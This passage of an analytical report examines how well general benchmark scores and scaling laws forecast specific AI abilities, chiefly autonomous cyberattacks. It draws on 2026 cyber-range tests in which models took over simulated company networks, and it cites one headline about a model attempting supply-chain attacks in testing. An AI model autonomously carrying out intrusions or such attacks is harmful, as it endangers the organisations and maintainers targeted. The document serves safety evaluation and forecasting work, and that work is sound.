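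*Measuring mental capacity* compares the two theories and agrees that they are statistically indistinguishable, but notes that they imply very different things about how the brain works. Similarly, in AI models, one general procedure or thousands of widely shared rules could produce the same correlations. But a missing rule should cause only local failures, while a fault in the general procedure should affect every benchmark.

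*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) tentatively suggests that test-takers' expected scores, rather than correlations, might distinguish the theories. If only a few factors exist, the expected scores of all test-takers must lie on a line, a plane or a similar low-dimensional surface, whereas a large number of separate abilities imposes no such limit. Noise would make this test hard to apply to a few dozen AI models.

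### When everything improves at once

In Thomson's experiment, each die falls independently of the others. But a larger or better-trained model tends to have better rules of almost every kind, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate even if the benchmarks draw on none of the same rules.

The connection between individual rules can be very weak. Suppose two benchmarks each depend on 100 rules, with none in common, and a score is the sum of how well the rules work. If the quality of any two rules has a correlation of only 0.05 across models, the correlation between the two scores is

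(100 × 0.05) / (1 + 99 × 0.05) = 0.84

When many rules are added together, their individual variations largely cancel out, while the small influence they all share adds up. Scores also rise together in the quantization model, because larger models have all the skills of smaller ones and some more.

Comparing old models with new ones strengthens the effect. Suppose older models average 20% on two benchmarks and newer ones average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points within each generation. Even if the two benchmarks are unrelated within each generation, their correlation across equal numbers of old and new models will be 0.9. Epoch AI warns that this affects its own figures. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order.

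Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below it. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on the five benchmarks. After this adjustment, the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71, and one factor explained 77% of the remaining variation, down from 90% before the adjustment. Scores on a benchmark usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so a straight line probably leaves some of the time trend in the data.

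In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) used a much larger sample of 4,395 models and 19 tasks, and controlled for model size by removing the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The strength of the leading factor fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from roughly 62% to 49% of the total variation.

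Most of the correlation therefore survives either adjustment, but neither study adjusted for date and computing power together. Models released in the same month can differ greatly in the computing power used to train them. So can models of the same size, because developers can train a small model on a great deal of text. The remaining correlation may come from a general ability, shared rules, or differences in training that the adjustments missed.

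There are also signs that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning. But the last figure is almost meaningless on its own, because scores from four models can vary in at most three independent ways, so the leading factor would explain at least a third of the variation even in random data. The later models also scored close to full marks on some of the tests, which leaves little real variation for any factor to explain.

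### Why a smooth average can hide erratic tasks

Even with a strong general factor, an overall trend may not predict single abilities well, because averages are smoother than the task scores that make them up. If a model gets half of 100 questions right, chance alone gives its score a standard error of 5 points. For the average of 46 such tests, the standard error is only 0.7 points. The average can therefore rise steadily while the scores on many individual tasks jump about.

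Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to get from general trends to particular tasks. They reduce a model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few capability numbers, s₁, s₂ and so on, and then fit an S-shaped curve for each new task:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + c)))

The weights *w* measure how much the task depends on each capability. The method uses existing models' scores, so researchers don't have to train a new series of models of different sizes. But it predicts from benchmark scores, not directly from training compute, so a forecaster first has to know or estimate a future model's other scores.

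Kearns argues that the leading capability in this method is mostly a stand-in for model size, and that the method fits the observed benchmarks too closely. Kearns's alternative lets size influence the capabilities and treats each score as an imperfect measurement of them. To compare the two methods, Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, fitted its scores for the weakest 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The alternative predicted them more accurately. Size alone predicted many tasks poorly, accounting for 52% of the variation in scores on the best-predicted task and 12% on the worst.

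Specific abilities are much harder to predict than loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer and colleagues, attributes part of the difficulty to multiple-choice scoring, which depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 30% to 40% as models grow, so the loss on that answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92. If the probability of one wrong answer also rises from 25% to 45%, the model's choice changes from right to wrong. A forecaster who knows only the loss on the right answer can't predict that change.

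### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often scores on individual tasks follow a simple trend. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, including well-known tests of reading and common sense. They looked for tasks whose scores fit the curve

y = a e^(cx) + b

where *y* is the score, *x* is the model's average loss on separate text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to each task. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

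The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. When they used web pages, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on another. The order reversed when they used computer code.

The 39% depends on the models and test setup as well as the tasks. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, and at least three behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the original study, which used fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the second project. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. With more or different models, some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular, and some of the 18 regular ones irregular.

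Competing heuristics could produce such irregular curves, as when GPT-2 XL did worse at closing brackets than smaller models. But noise, scoring rules and a narrow range of models could produce them too, and Lourie and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals. Their count is much better evidence that single tasks are hard to forecast than that patchworks of heuristics make them so.

### Better forecasts from more detail

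Some of the unpredictability comes from summarising a model with a single average. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast a model's scores on 66 tasks. Its inputs were the model's scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 pieces of text, and it predicted scores for the rest of the training run. They compared it with a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss, and they gave that method the true future loss.

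The network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard method. The gap varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Always predicting the task's past average | S-shaped curve | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

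*Average error in percentage points.*

On MMLU and BoolQ, even predictions made with perfect knowledge of the future loss were hardly better than assuming that a model would score the same as past models. The standard method's errors were about four times as large on new families of models as on new training runs of familiar ones. It correctly picked which of two training set-ups would end up with the higher score about 64% of the time, compared with 77% for the network.

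An error of 2 points is impressive, but these are short-range forecasts. The network needs early scores from the training run it is predicting, and Hu and colleagues tested it on models with at most 12 billion parameters. It may be much less useful for forecasting an ability that no existing model has shown.

Other results are more favourable to simple laws. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites Krajewski and colleagues (2025), who found that scores often follow simple power laws in training compute if researchers control the rest of the set-up. This may not help outsiders much, because successive commercial models differ in many ways at once.

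Poorly chosen training settings, such as how fast a model learns, can also hide a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. They found an accurate scaling law when they tried 256 combinations of settings for each size, but could not find a reliable one with only 4 or 16. Small models were especially sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

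This result is about loss and does not change the count of predictable tasks. Lourie and colleagues still cite the 39% figure and did not repeat the count with better-tuned models. They rely instead on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when their sizes and designs differ. A developer could therefore know that two planned models will have nearly the same abilities without knowing what those abilities will be.

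## How well do aggregate scores forecast dangerous capabilities?

Governments and developers want to know when a model will be able to do a specific harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network and taking it over without human help. They can use an aggregate score to predict this only if success at the task closely follows the score.

### From an index to a single task

An invented example shows how much can go wrong. Suppose an index of general ability predicts that the next model will complete a network intrusion in 30% of its attempts. Success at single tasks doesn't follow the index exactly, so the forecaster also needs to know how widely tasks scatter around the prediction. The usual scale for this is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where *p* is the probability of success. On this scale, 30% is −0.85. If tasks scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation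 of one unit, 95% of them will lie within 1.96 units of it:

−0.85 ± 1.96 = −2.81 to 1.11

These limits correspond to success rates of about 6% and 75%, so the forecast covers both a model that nearly always fails and one that usually succeeds.

The range widens further if the forecaster must also guess the next model's index score. If that guess adds an independent error of 0.7 units, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 0.7²) = 1.22, and the range becomes 4% to 82%.

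Forecasts of dates are just as uncertain. If the log-odds of success rise by two units a year, the index predicts that models will reach a 50% success rate in about five months, but the 95% range runs from seven months ago to 17 months from now. Models may therefore already have the ability, and only testing them on the task itself would show whether they do.

Even the low end of the range isn't reassuring if an attacker can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 6% of the time has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But real attempts are seldom independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill may fail all ten for the same reason.

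None of this uncertainty is visible in the index, because an average over many tasks is much smoother than any one of them.

### What happened in cybersecurity in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three out of ten attempts.

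The institute then built harder ranges. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its technical report on the hardest one, Zero Energy, describes a company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The institute ran three OpenAI models on it. As the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, two of them succeeded in every completed run and the third never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

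| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78% under these conditions, because a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

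The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute tested them without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, but without login credentials. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users.

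The result is therefore strong evidence that the two Astra models can take over a hardened network from the inside when nobody is defending it. It is much weaker evidence about attacks on a real company, where a model might have to get in first and avoid detection. The test conditions probably don't explain the difference between the models, though GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger text budget or different instructions.

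### What earlier results would have predicted

The AI Security Institute's trend lines for cyber tasks proved too slow. The institute measures a time horizon for these tasks, much as METR does for software. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, which implies 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate for 80% reliability to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed even the faster trend. The institute had warned that the curve described past results and was not a prediction.

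Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar result by another method. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to the results since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Someone who had extended the line would have expected Mythos Preview's abilities around November rather than April. Seven months is a modest error for a long-range forecast, but defenders would lose most of the time they had planned for.

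A general index is even further removed from the task than these cyber trends. If every score so far on a new test such as Zero Energy is zero, the Epoch Capabilities Index can only place the test's difficulty well above the best model's capability. Beyond that point, a slightly higher difficulty fits the zeros as well as a vastly higher one, so the index can't be used to estimate how much more capable a model must be to succeed.

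GPT-6 Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol show how much improvement can vary between tests. The table combines OpenAI's result for computer use with cyber results from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests models' security abilities. FrontierCyber tests whether models can attack real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether they can carry out an attack from start to finish. The last column shows GPT-6 Astra's odds of success, p / (1 − p), divided by GPT-5.6 Sol's.

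| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | – |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs | – |

On the log-odds scale, the five gains we can calculate have a standard deviation of about 0.7. This is the spread of gains rather than of success rates, but it suggests that the one unit in the invented example is not too large. The five also exclude the two most extreme results. On one test, the model went from failing every attempt to succeeding on every attempt, and on another it made no visible progress. A forecaster who knew only GPT-6 Astra's overall improvement could not have predicted which of these would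 happen on a given test.

Irregular's difficulty levels also didn't predict how well the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed. It did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Part of the surprise may have come from how much developers scaled up their models, rather than from cyber ability growing out of step with general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fit the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. In his view, the real change was that developers could make models larger again. If so, a forecast based on size might have worked, but only for someone who knew the size in advance.

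### A spike behind the average

An average score can hide a dangerous strength in a single area. In the invented example, only 2.5% of tasks should have a success rate above 75%. But suppose a government is concerned about 20 harmful tasks, each with a predicted success rate of 30%, and the actual rates vary independently around that prediction. The chance that at least one exceeds 75% is then 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, and it rises with the number of tasks.

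Even an index for one field can combine skills that develop at different rates. A cyberattacker usually has to find a flaw in some software and then work out how to use it to do something unauthorised, which is called exploitation. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploitation with Claude Mythos Preview, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because most of the benchmarks in its cyber index measure exploitation.

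Evidence from real software was ambiguous. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos was better at this mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter.

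### A missing step behind a high average

The opposite error is to assume that a model with a high average can do everything the average seems to imply. It is also a mistake to relax because the model can't, since improving one skill can make it much more likely to succeed. Suppose a harmful task requires 20 skills, each used once, and every step has to work. A model that succeeds 95% of the time with 19 of the skills and 1% of the time with the twentieth has an average of 90%, but completes the task only 0.4% of the time. If a later model also reaches 95% on the last skill, the average rises only to 95%, while success on the whole task rises to 36%.

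A forecaster who looked at the average score before the change would overestimate the danger, while one who looked at the failures on the whole task would think more was missing than really was.

Exploitation may have been a missing step of this kind. If models could already find flaws well but seldom exploit them, getting better at exploitation would have let them complete whole attacks without improving much at other skills. Epoch AI's evidence fits this account but doesn't establish it, because Epoch didn't measure how often weakness in each skill had prevented a complete attack.

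Another possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the ability to do research during an attack. According to Thesis9, the Astra models treated Zero Energy as an open problem, tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. Testers could check this explanation by giving the older GPT-5.6 Sol the results of the Astra models' research and seeing whether it completed the rest of the attack. The institute plans a related test in which models will start either outside the network or with a foothold inside, to measure breaking in separately from moving around afterwards.

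A missing step also makes the jaggedness index hard to interpret. Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in the index from one model to the next might be an early warning. When a model acquires the last skill it needs for a harmful task, its weakest score rises towards the others, so the index falls just as the danger increases. But the index rises when a model becomes unusually good at a dangerous skill. Since danger can increase in both cases, a forecaster has to look at the model's scores on individual skills.

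### Does a higher floor make spikes more likely?

An average score may miss a particular danger, but Morris and colleagues argue that it can still indicate when dangers in general are becoming more likely. They call the level a model reaches across all areas its general floor. They expect specialised abilities to develop more readily when this floor is higher, because complex harmful acts, such as planning a biological attack, seldom depend on one narrow skill. These acts require a model to combine reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge.

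To illustrate, suppose there are 20 harmful tasks, each requiring five skills, and a model has a 50% chance of having each skill, independently of the others. On average, it will have all five skills for 0.6 of the tasks and exactly four for about three. If the probability rises to 80%, it will have all five for between six and seven tasks and exactly four for about eight. The higher probability thus increases both the number of tasks the model can do and the number it is one skill away from doing.

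The cyber results partly support the argument. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the AI Security Institute's view that cyber attack abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, without explicit training. Models from two competing companies also reached a similar level within a short time, which further supports the argument.

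But general ability and cyber ability have both been rising, so one would seem to predict the other even if they were unrelated. A better test would compare models with the same general score. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the institute expects to test models from other companies. If Fable 5.2 also completed Zero Energy, that would strengthen the case that general ability is what matters, while failure on every attempt would show that general ability is not enough.

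Epoch AI notes that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from partway through development, was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version released in April was much stronger. Whatever caused this gain late in development may also have raised general ability, so the comparison doesn't refute the argument, but a forecaster who relied on the early version's results would have underestimated the released one.

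The argument is too strong if taken literally. If the floor means a model's worst performance on any task, it can stay very low while the model becomes dangerous. GPT-6 Astra misjudged whether two books would fit on a shelf in a photograph, but it also took over Zero Energy in every completed run, which didn't require judging the size of a gap in a photograph. The relevant floor is the model's worst performance across the skills that a particular attack needs.

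Morris and colleagues partly anticipate this. They warn that a spike could surprise anyone who tracks only the floor, and that a very uneven model might change society in major ways long before its floor is high. They also think a highly uneven model may be less able to carry out long plans on its own, because people have to fill the gaps. A low floor is therefore somewhat reassuring when a model acts alone, but much less so when it helps a skilled attacker who can supply whatever it lacks.

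The argument is the same whether a higher floor comes from better general methods or from many more heuristics. The mechanism matters more for how fast the last gap closes. Improving one general method that serves many tasks could close the last gap in several attacks at once. If each gap needs its own rules, the gaps should close one by one, unless many of those rules depend on a shared part.

### Testing for the threat itself

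The most direct alternative to forecasting from a general score is to have the model attempt the harmful task in a safe setting. Zero Energy did this and provided evidence that no aggregate score could have. The AI Security Institute treats such results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model might do more with better tools or instructions.

Direct tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability, but they may give no warning before it does. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and then two newer models succeeded every time. Sol's failures did little to predict this, because repeated failures on a whole task don't show whether a model is one step from success or twenty.

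Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were near that point, which made the models look more alike than they were. Newer benchmarks, such as ExploitBench, showed a clearer difference. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in a browser component and gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. In June, Epoch AI still considered it far from saturated, but Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%. Irregular's elite challenges still leave room to measure progress because neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of them, but a score of zero for both models can't show whether the newer one is closer.

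Developers can gain some time by testing models before release. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The company could then strengthen its safeguards before the public had access. Such testing gives society weeks or months to prepare for an ability that already exists, which is useful but much less time than an ideal forecast would provide.

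### Scores for parts of the task

Scores for component skills can show progress that a test of the whole task misses. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks cyber tasks at four levels, from tasks suited to a person without technical training to tasks that need an expert. It also tracks precursor skills, which it calls "upstream of hazardous capabilities", separately from simplified versions of the hazardous tasks.

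Scores on the expert-level cyber tasks did give some warning that full attacks were getting closer. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them and became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

They would have found it harder to say how close. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had been as hard as a typical expert task, a model that got 73% of such tasks right would almost never have completed all of them. Mythos Preview completed them all in three out of ten attempts, so most of the steps must have been easier than a typical expert task, or the model must have recovered from its mistakes, but we can't tell which from the component score alone.

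Counting completed steps is more informative, because it gives forecasters the kind of detail they need to spot a missing step. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts. The three successful attempts contributed 96 steps, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. If the model were equally likely to get stuck at every step, a 30% success rate would imply that failed attempts ended after about 12 steps on average. With only ten attempts, the difference could be luck, but it suggests that the early steps were fairly easy for the model and that the obstacles came later.

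Component scores work only if testers know what the components are. They can list the steps in advance on a range with a planned route, but Zero Energy had none, so the models had to find their own. Testing each skill separately also won't measure the ability to combine them.

### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

Another approach describes tasks and models on the same set of scales. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate each question's demands on 18 scales, such as reasoning or knowledge of a field. They estimate a model's ability on each scale from its results at different levels of demand, then predict how it will do on new questions. In a test with 15 models and 63 tasks, this method predicted success better than methods that learn directly from the text of the questions, particularly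 on kinds of task not used to fit the predictions.

For a forecaster, the main advantage of demand profiles is that people can rate a task before any model has succeeded at it. An index such as Epoch's can't place a test on its scale if every model scores zero. A demand profile could still show that a network intrusion requires a high level of planning, and that planning is the only demand the best models don't meet.

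The method still depends on the chosen scales capturing whatever makes a task hard for a model. Llama-3.2-1B multiplied far better in code than in symbols, but the two versions demand nearly the same knowledge and reasoning from a person, so ratings based on those demands would miss most of the difference. Zhou and colleagues also predicted answers to single questions, whereas attacks that take a model 15 hours or more involve a long series of choices that nobody can rate in advance.

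### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Extra training can show that a weaker model is close to gaining an ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that still scored no better than chance on a task and trained them further on examples of it. This made the ability appear in smaller models. By varying the number of examples, they estimated when larger models would gain the ability without extra training. In some cases, their predictions were correct for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

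If a model already has most of the rules it needs but connects them badly, a small amount of training might make them work together. Fine-tuning would then be a good way to detect a missing step. A model that improves after a few examples is probably closer to the ability than one that needs thousands.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four standard benchmarks, including school mathematics and general knowledge, where examples are plentiful. Examples of complete network intrusions are much rarer and longer. Fine-tuning a model for a harmful task also makes it better at that task, so developers would have to protect it carefully. A forecast that extends to a fourfold increase in computing power may cover only one new generation of models, or less.

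### Forecasts of rare behaviour

A model may also be able to do something harmful but do it so rarely that a small test misses it. If 1,000 test prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers per million prompts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model will produce a particular harmful answer to each test prompt, even if it didn't do so in the test. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add prompts, and extend that trend. They used this method to forecast behaviour such as helping to synthesise dangerous chemicals, across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

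Unlike the others, this method forecasts how an existing model will behave when many more people use it, not what the next model will be able to do. It can still correct the common error of treating a few dozen failed attempts as proof that a model lacks an ability. It works less well for long attacks, because each attempt may cost hundreds of dollars and the probability of a particular successful sequence is hard to estimate.

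### Looking inside the model

Researchers might in principle detect an ability forming before it shows in a model's answers. In small models that learned binary addition, a probe got better at reading the carries from the models' activations while the answers hardly improved. A similar signal for a dangerous skill would be very useful.

It is hard to know what to look for inside a model. Addition has a known algorithm, so researchers knew that carries would matter, but nobody has a list of the internal parts that a network intrusion requires. Circuits have also been only a modest guide to errors, even in simple tasks. How strongly a sum engaged the digit circuit predicted errors no better than the model's own uncertainty did. For now, inspecting a model's internals is more useful for explaining an ability that testers have already found than for predicting one.

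### When should a score trigger a test?

General scores have a more limited use in deciding when to run the expensive tests. For example, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. The policy defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.

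General scores have a less definite role in more recent documents. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's model card for Mythos includes the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but reporting such a score doesn't mean using it to trigger tests. Morris and colleagues say the developers' frameworks focus on detecting spikes in specific dangerous areas, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and propose tracking the general floor as well.

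OpenAI's framework defines its thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. No general score can establish either ability, and OpenAI's rating of the Astra models relied on cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute considers its Zero Energy results to support that rating.

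If developers do use a general score as a trigger, they should set it much lower than the score at which they expect danger. Suppose, in the invented example, that a developer wants no more than a 5% chance of skipping the test on a model whose true success rate is above 10%. On the log-odds scale, 10% is −2.20, and the prediction has to be at least 1.64 units below that to allow for the scatter. This gives −3.84, so the developer would have to start testing when the predicted success rate is only about 2%. Many of these tests would find nothing, but a false alarm takes a few days of computing and staff time, while a model with a missed ability could be released to the public without safeguards.
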